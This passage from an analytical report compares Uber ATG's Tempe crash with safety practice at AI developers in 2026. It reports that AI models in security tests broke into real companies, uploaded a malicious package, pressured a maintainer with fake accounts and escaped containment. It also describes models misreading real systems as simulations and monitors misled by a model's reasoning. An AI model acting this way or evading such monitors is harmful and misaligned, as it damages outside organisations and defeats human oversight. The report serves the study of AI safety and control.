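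OpenAI also corrected the mistake quickly. By Sunday 27 April it could see the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. It said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems block future launches, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. This would give testers an agreed ground for stopping, which Miller's colleagues did not have.

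The account is candid, but OpenAI wrote it. It leaves out how many testers had doubts, how strongly they expressed them, who made the decision, and whether a deadline or a competitor influenced it. To judge whether OpenAI has kept its promise, outsiders would need to know which launches it has since delayed because of testers' impressions.

### Safety teams and the people who leave them

OpenAI's best-known safety team lasted less than a year. In July 2023 the company set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team, moving the remaining members to other groups.

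Leike left OpenAI in open disagreement with its leaders. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* recounts that he thought safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and unnamed people told Fortune that the company had turned down the team's requests.

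The promise was vague enough for both sides to feel wronged. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, spread over four years, and the company's total was growing fast. If the total tripled each year, that 20% would be about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two, even before it was spread over four years. OpenAI could have kept the promise and still left the team with a small share. Records of what the team requested and received would show whether OpenAI kept it.

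In October 2024 OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI. Early in 2025 OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which judges what safeguards a model's risks require, got a new leader, and a spokesperson confirmed the change about two months later. A reorganisation doesn't necessarily weaken safety work, and moving specialists into product teams can give them more influence. ATG's case suggests that whether the people who judge the risk report to the managers responsible for the launch is a more useful test than whether a team still exists. OpenAI's published announcements rarely give enough detail to apply that test.

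The most serious dispute concerns OpenAI's safety staff. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

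OpenAI said in a public statement that a thorough investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not disclosed its specific reasons for the dismissals.

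The three replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, denying that they had leaked concerns about how well the company could monitor its Astra model or acted improperly in their dealings with METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it.

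Nobody outside the company can yet tell who is right. ATG's dismissal of Ryan Kelley led to a similar dispute, in which he said he was fired for his safety complaints and Uber cited an incident at a stop sign. Someone who raises concerns may also have broken a rule, and a company may enforce a rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. The letter's claim about the effect on colleagues is easier to believe, whatever the reasons for the firings. If employees don't know which conversation with an outside auditor got someone fired, the safest course is to say less to auditors. OpenAI could reduce this fear, without discussing the three cases, by telling staff exactly what they may share.

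The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports the company's reply that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted in an interview that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, and that Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. The phrase "gambling with our lives" is a judgement about how much risk a company may take and does not identify a safeguard that Anthropic removed.

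Less is publicly known about how Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI organise their safety work. Meta moved most of its Responsible AI team into its generative AI group in November 2023. The main comparison for 2026 is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, grades companies on safety. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. Part of Meta's rise may be due to xAI's fall, which alone would have lifted Meta one place. The ranking also covers much more than safety teams, so a company can gain places by publishing more while its safety staff lose influence.

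### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for any model that reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case. This was softer than many headlines suggested, but it gave staff a written rule to invoke, which Miller had lacked.

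On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

One reason Anthropic gave was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave an ambiguous result, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. This uncertainty is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a poor one to give up the pause, because a cautious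 company has more cause to wait when it can't measure a danger. Anthropic says it did add the stricter safeguards in these uncertain cases.

Anthropic's argument about what one company can achieve is stronger. According to a RAND report, the highest level of security against theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic might have had to stop indefinitely if a rule had required security it could not build. Anthropic also argued that governments had been slow to act and had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

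Competition was also part of the decision. In a statement to Business Insider reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But such a pledge is meant to bind a company when keeping it becomes difficult, so it gives little protection if the company can drop it because competitors are moving fast.

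Critics disagreed about what the change meant. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw a broken commitment and that some no longer trusted any company's safety promises. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen them further. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, thought the policy had been inadequate from the start because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from current models, which would mean Anthropic gave up less than its other critics believe.

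The change resembles ATG's removal of the second operator. In both cases, managers openly replaced an established safeguard and gave practical reasons for doing so. ATG's tablet could not watch the driver, as a second operator could. Anthropic replaced a duty to stop with goals and reports, which can reveal a danger but cannot themselves halt training. Hardly anyone outside ATG knew about its change before Herzberg's death, whereas Anthropic explained its reasons publicly and publishes marked-up copies of later revisions. It made three such revisions by the end of May.

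It's also unclear whether Anthropic would have kept its old pledge to pause, because the company rewrote it before reaching the higher levels at which a pause was most likely.

Other developers have also dropped restrictions they had set for themselves. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, Max Tegmark, emphasised this change in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The French developer Mistral, which came last in the index, objected in the same article that the index's approach penalised companies that let customers download and adapt their models.

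On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a broad coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company used its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that suited it. The accompanying announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), presents this as a gap between branding and conduct. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026).

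Constantin (2026) points out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories rarely agree about AI. Safety researchers signed alongside people who want to build AI as fast as possible and are unlikely to regret the loss of a pledge to pause. Some signatories also run or helped to found other AI companies. This breadth shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it makes the statement weak evidence for any particular charge. The claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges also poorly describes the February change, which the company announced and the press covered widely. The statement's introduction accepts that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, so its main complaint is about hypocrisy, and it does not show that those rivals are safer.

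### The employees' letter

Many employees of these companies accept part of Anthropic's argument about competition. On 28 July 2026, employees of several developers published "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. A copy of the list made that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total was over 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and later reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

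The letter describes competitive pressure against slowing down alone, but does not ask for an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Similar pressure from Waymo made stopping look worse for ATG than it would have been if everyone had stopped.

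Unlike Miller's email, the letter does not accuse the signatories' employers of dropping safeguards. Senior people signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which OpenAI endorsed the idea and said the world might one day need to pace AI development. That endorsement made signing less risky than Miller's email was, and it committed OpenAI to little because the letter's request was to the government. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They may have feared for their jobs or simply wanted to avoid publicity.

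Competition also explains some of the weakening better than the rest. A company that stops training for a year while others continue may lose its business. Giving an outside tester another two or three weeks would hurt it far less, and OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-5. So the letter supports Anthropic's case for not promising a long pause on its own, but it does little to justify a three-day test.

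### Evidence against a general decline

Some evidence suggests that safety work at frontier developers is not being weakened in similar ways. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release because it judged the model too good at finding security flaws in software. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that on 9 June the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, which it described as similarly capable. Anthropic may have used the two months to build safeguards, or its caution may have lasted only until a launch became attractive. Either way, it gave up revenue in the meantime for a stated safety reason, and ATG did nothing comparable before the crash. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, though only once its own models had caused harm.

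Other delays are weaker evidence about the companies. Days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, and opened it to everyone on 9 July. Both restrictions came from the government, so neither shows that the company's own safety staff could have stopped the release.

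Companies have also begun to test for more dangers and publish more about them. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July 2026 because of its broader range of tests and its work with outside testers. This is consistent with the reports of hurried testing, since a company can run more tests and spend less time on each. Anthropic's regular risk reports are a clearer improvement, because a written assessment gives outsiders specific claims to dispute.

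Larger safety teams would also be evidence against a decline, but headcount means little unless it is compared with workload. If a company doubles its safety staff but releases four times as many models, each release gets half as much staff time. ATG had plenty of operators in Tempe but still assigned only one to each car.

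## How far does the comparison between road testing and AI development hold?

Few writers have applied the Tempe case to frontier AI developers in detail. Macrae meant his framework to cover autonomous and intelligent systems in general, but he based it on a single car crash, so the comparison still needs testing. It assumes that AI developers, like ATG, run unfinished systems whose failures can affect outsiders, and rely on safeguards without checking that those safeguards work. The closest parallel is a group of cybersecurity tests in which AI models broke into the systems of real organisations.

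### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

Developers measure how well a model can attack computer systems, partly to decide what safeguards it needs. A common exercise is "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI used exercises from Irregular, an outside testing company.

Two mistakes turned some of these exercises into real attacks. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers gave one fictional target a name that matched a real but little-known internet domain, and their usual check missed the match. The test environment was also open to the internet, although the models were told it was not. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this to a "misunderstanding". *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin,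 2026) cites a source who said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

The fullest account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. It covers four incidents in seven test runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours without human input. The instructions did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released versions.

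| Claude model | What it did | What it wrote about its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software; 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly called them a simulation |
| Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data in bulk from a real company with the fictional target's name, and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
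| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system | Called the internet a full replica, then stopped on finding that it was real |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this run in depth |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. In September it decided that it had trusted that reasoning too much. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly,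 and that its pre-release checks had missed this. Anthropic still called the configuration error the proximate cause. This resembles the NTSB's account of Tempe, where the probable cause was also the last in a series of failures.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice by using publicly available credentials. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini stopped after determining that the companies were real, and that Google did not consider this misalignment. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. Gemini's three stops are better evidence than one would be, but reruns like Anthropic's would show whether those stops were typical.

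Two other incidents had different causes. In one, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond the intended exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In the other incident, the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent gained internet access on its own through a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

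### Where the tests resemble Tempe

ATG switched off Volvo's emergency braking and relied on the operator, much as the AI developers switched off their usual safeguards and relied on the network being closed when it was open. Anthropic later ran the filters from one of its released models on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth, and found they would have blocked all three. Like Volvo's simulation of the crash, this was a company testing its own product after the event.

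ATG had less of an excuse than Anthropic, though, because ATG and Volvo managed to run their braking systems together within nine months. Anthropic's filters react to any instruction to attack a computer, so they would have ended the exercise almost immediately. A developer that wants to measure hacking ability has to replace the filters with something equally good, which makes it more important to check the replacement.

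Both companies also had records that would have revealed the problem. ATG's managers rarely watched the cabin video. Anthropic looked for break-ins in its test records only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the earliest incident dated from January. Random spot checks would have worked well in Tempe but would probably have failed at Anthropic. TechSpot reports that the first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. Someone reading 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six (1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰). Trying to open a public website from inside the test environment would have taken much less work.

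The clearest parallel with ATG's wish for a smoother ride is Anthropic's training of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, and rewarded it for giving up. It trained a second version without those tasks and also penalised it for asking the user unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but the gap was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

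This is better evidence of a trade-off between safety and convenience than anything about ATG's braking rules, because Anthropic itself gives the reason. It is weaker evidence of negligence, because Anthropic's researchers had little proof at the time that the tasks helped and some sign that they made the model lazy, whereas ATG's staff already knew that people sometimes step into the road.

ATG's mistakes in Tempe affected only its own cars, but a misconfiguration at one supplier exposed the models of four competing developers. Outside testing adds a layer of safety only if the tester's own precautions work, and if every developer hires the same tester, one failure there can affect them all.

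### Do people watch AI agents any better?

Complacency could not have been the problem in Anthropic's long runs, because nobody was watching the models. It matters more in everyday use, when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) asks a person to approve its actions. Users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can instead choose an "auto mode", in which a filter checks the actions. If the filter refuses three in a row, the tool prompts the user to decide what to do. Anthropic thinks a model would find it very hard to carry out such an attack without the user knowing.

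That may be true, but it makes the user the last safeguard, as the operator was in Tempe. The filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that attack looked like an ordinary exercise. At that rate, three refusals in a row would be rare, and the user might never be asked.

Competing tasks encourage complacency, and people usually give work to an AI agent so that they can do something else. The lesson about inattention therefore probably applies at least as strongly to supervising agents. The lesson about reaction time mostly doesn't apply to requests for approval, because an agent can wait for an answer, unlike a car at 44 mph. But the agent won't wait if the user lets it act without asking.

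How often people click "approve" is not enough to tell whether they are complacent. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and one of them is harmful. A person who reads every request carefully approves 99.9% of them, while a person who approves all of them without reading scores 100%. To tell the two apart, a company would have to plant harmful requests and see how often people reject them, much as ATG trained operators in cars that made planned mistakes for them to correct.

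People also can't read everything that agents do. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents to 481 million records, a first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer inspection. Anthropic had Claude read these, which would have taken one person roughly 80 years of full-time work at a minute each. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced model to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning.

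An AI monitor doesn't get bored, but it can make the same mistake as the model it is monitoring. If it relies on that model's explanation, it has much the same weakness as a second safety operator who looks away whenever the first one does. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

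Anthropic's newer monitors, which can stop a run in progress, reliably caught these incidents. But the company built them after it knew what to look for, just as ATG tested its new software on the crash it had spent six months studying. More generally, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

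### Harm that nobody notices

Harm from AI can be much easier to overlook than Herzberg's death was. Neither Anthropic nor the companies its models had attacked knew about the first three break-ins until late July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Harm is even harder to trace when a chatbot slightly worsens many people's decisions, as the flattering version of GPT-4o may have done, because there may be no event to investigate.

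This strengthens the case for reviewing records, since a developer can't count on victims to report a failure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper, also counts events that nearly cause harm as incidents. It invokes normal accident theory, which implies that severe incidents will eventually happen in systems this complex. A developer that takes this seriously would investigate near misses instead of waiting for something worse, which is close to what Miller wanted ATG to do.

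The same difference makes Tempe a poor guide to how companies will change. ATG rebuilt its safety organisation because of a death. The test incidents also led to reforms, but they killed no one and did limited damage, so developers have had less reason to question the rest of their safeguards.

### Forty cars and a billion users

ATG had 40 cars in Tempe, while the most popular AI products have more than a billion users. If a billion people each have one conversation a week, a fault that harms the user in one conversation in a million harms 1,000 people a week. This difference in scale strengthens the argument for finding faults before release.

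Scale also helps developers find faults and gives them far more evidence than ATG's mileage did. If a particular failure never appeared in a billion conversations, developers could be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about three per billion, provided that someone would have noticed it and that future conversations resemble the past ones. The argument that experience on the road proves little is therefore weaker for common, visible faults in a popular product. It still applies to rare disasters and unnoticed failures, and some of the evidence has to be gathered again for each new model.

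A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it from everyone at once, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. It can't do this with a model that users have downloaded. Claims Journal reports that the US government nevertheless told developers it would exempt such models from its planned voluntary safety testing.

The 2026 incidents happened in tests, so the figure to compare with the size of ATG's fleet is the number of test runs, not the number of users. Anthropic had accumulated more than 141,000 runs before anyone searched them for break-ins, which is the kind of learning lag that Macrae described.

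### Who investigates?

AI has no general equivalent of the NTSB. After the Hugging Face attack, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined OpenAI's information over six days and wrote a 91-page report. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish that much detail. UK AISI investigated its own incident, though Anthropic analyzed it separately.

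Access has improved. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks and to let employees share confidential information. In October it gave METR employee-level access to its systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). METR may learn a lot this way, but its access depends on an agreement with the company it is investigating.

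Voluntary disclosure had some effect. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Irregular notified the affected developers in late July. But Google confirmed its three incidents only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says that Google kept them quiet for months, though the delay was about seven weeks if Google first heard from Irregular.

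AI development has no investigator like the NTSB, so outsiders can't examine an AI company's safety culture as the NTSB examined ATG's. That weakens the comparison as evidence, but the lesson that someone independent should examine safety culture still holds. Even the NTSB had trouble judging what it found. Its project manager, Ensar Becic, said that investigators kept asking how to tell whether a company's precautions were adequate when no standards existed, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. Anyone investigating an AI company would face the same difficulty.

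### Models that respond to tests and barriers

ATG's software could not tell a test track from a street, so a track test would have been a fair guide to what the car would do on Mill Avenue. AI models can pick up signs that they are being tested, and this can change what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%.

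In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 treated real systems as simulated and attacked them. This danger is the opposite of the more obvious worry, that a model behaves better when it treats something as a test. Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of the runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning described the surroundings or the people in them as fake, which was correct in the simulation.

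An invented example shows how much this can distort a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks and treats 43% of test tasks as tests. If it misbehaves in only 0.1% of the tasks it treats as tests, testers will measure a rate of about 0.6%. If it misbehaves in 5% of them, the measured rate will be about 2.7%. cheema complains that Anthropic has published little about the direction or size of the effect, so readers don't know which way to correct the results.

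The case for more testing before release is therefore weaker for AI models than it was for ATG's cars, but the tests aren't useless. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

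Models can also work around the barriers meant to contain them, which the Tempe car could not do. The OpenAI agent found a vulnerability that let it escape, and Mythos 5 often tried similar actions after a filter blocked it. AI therefore needs extra layers of safety more than ATG did, but each layer may add less protection than it would against a passive machine, because a capable model may get past several in the same way. UK AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

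## What can stop a company from weakening its own safety function?

A company's safety function is the people and units whose job is to assess risk and to object to or stop unsafe work. No internal protection can fully stop determined leaders from weakening it, because they control its budget and staff. But ATG's managers don't seem to have set out to make their cars dangerous. They removed one safeguard at a time for practical reasons, and internal rules can make managers more likely to notice when they are doing this. Outside reviewers and laws matter more when leaders weaken safety knowingly.

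### A safety unit outside operations

ATG's head of operations ran the tests and also judged whether they were safe. The usual remedy is a separate safety unit that reports to the chief executive or the board, so that its staff lose nothing when a launch is delayed.

A safety unit also needs its own funding. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the accident board found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their resources. It recommended an independent engineering authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule and with control over every waiver of a technical requirement. This was expert judgement based on a close study of one organisation, and it doesn't show how many accidents such units prevent.

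Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The leaders' power to overrule the group is acceptable if the committee learns of each rejection and the reasons for it, since somebody has to make the final decision. A bigger worry is that the group is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. If some of them run the products the group assesses, they have the same conflict of interest as ATG's head of operations.

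### Review before anyone removes a safeguard

Chemical plants have a procedure called "management of change". Since 1992, US rules have required plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to consider the technical basis of a change and its effect on safety before making it.

At ATG, a reviewer would have had to ask what the second operator did and what would do it once that operator was removed. The tablet took over the logging, but nothing replaced the second operator's role in keeping the driver alert. By asking the same question about disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking, the reviewer would have found that Uber's own software did not brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash.

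A company can evade this kind of review by defining "change" narrowly. The chemical rule covers equipment and procedures more clearly than staffing. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended extending the rule to reorganisations and budget cuts. An AI developer could likewise review every change to its filters without ever reviewing a cut in the time its testers are given.

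Reviewers can also approve a series of changes that each look harmless, as happened with the training changes behind OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. This is less likely if they keep a list of the safeguards still in place and judge each proposal against the whole list.

### The power to halt work

Robbie Miller wanted junior employees at ATG to be able to stop testing. OpenAI built a more elaborate version of this power in 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

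OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

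In OpenAI's new monitoring, detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine what the model did. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, which have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Whoever wants to continue therefore has to show that the alarm was false, whereas Miller had to persuade his managers that the cars were dangerous enough to stop.

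The arrangement failed within five weeks. On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, five times the 30 minutes in the August rule, until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and decided to restart the model's training from scratch.

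OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself goes down, a sensible default after September's failure. But the 35 seconds start only once someone has decided to intervene. If an alert takes 15 minutes to arrive and staff use the full 30 minutes to check it, the model runs for 45 minutes before the 35 seconds begin. OpenAI has removed the human decision for the clearest case. The system automatically pauses the work if a frontier research model reaches the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

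These procedures have changed some decisions. OpenAI gave up weeks of training, and it said publicly in November that it had held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards. But both pauses followed incidents, and the evidence about the held-back models comes from OpenAI. It also has a reason to present its safeguards favorably, because California is suing it. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and those about the summer don't show whether the newer procedures work.

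OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models being monitored. If it finds almost nothing for a year, a manager might want to cut it, much as ATG's operators stopped watching a road where nothing happened. A few days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

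### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ATG's safety case would have had to argue, with evidence, that one person could reliably catch whatever the software missed. Making that argument would have drawn attention to the research on complacency and to the 18 operators ATG had already caught using phones.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says a company should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, employee use and public release, and requires a model and its safeguards to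 pass a safety review before each move between these stages. Reviewing a model before employees use it makes sense because the 2026 break-ins happened before release.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A recently completed safety case for the aircraft type had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They had left about 40% of the hazards they identified "open".

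AI developers face the same temptation because the team that writes the safety argument usually wants the run to go ahead. A company can reduce this temptation by paying someone else to look for flaws in the argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. Such a review is inexpensive and may catch errors, but it is a poor substitute for an independent critic because the model is reviewing the case for its own safety.

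### Do safety management systems reduce accidents?

The safety management system (SMS) that the NTSB asked ATG to complete would have combined protections like these. Most of the evidence suggests that such systems reduce accidents, but it is weak.

Lynda Robson and colleagues reviewed studies of workplace safety management systems in 2007. Most of the results were positive, some showed no effect, and none showed harm. But because the studies were few, varied and generally weak in method, the reviewers would not recommend for or against the systems. In a 2012 review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Matthew Thomas also found few good evaluations. Organisations that put real effort into these systems tended to have better safety performance, but researchers disagreed about which parts mattered most.

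These comparisons may partly reflect good management, since a well-run company is more likely to take its SMS seriously and to have fewer accidents. The record of US airlines doesn't settle whether an SMS prevents accidents either, because fatal crashes were already very rare when regulators issued the 2015 rule requiring airlines to adopt one.

### Internal audit

ATG had a phone ban and cameras to enforce it, but nobody checked that managers watched the video. Checking this is a job for internal audit, a team that examines whether the rest of the company's risk management works.

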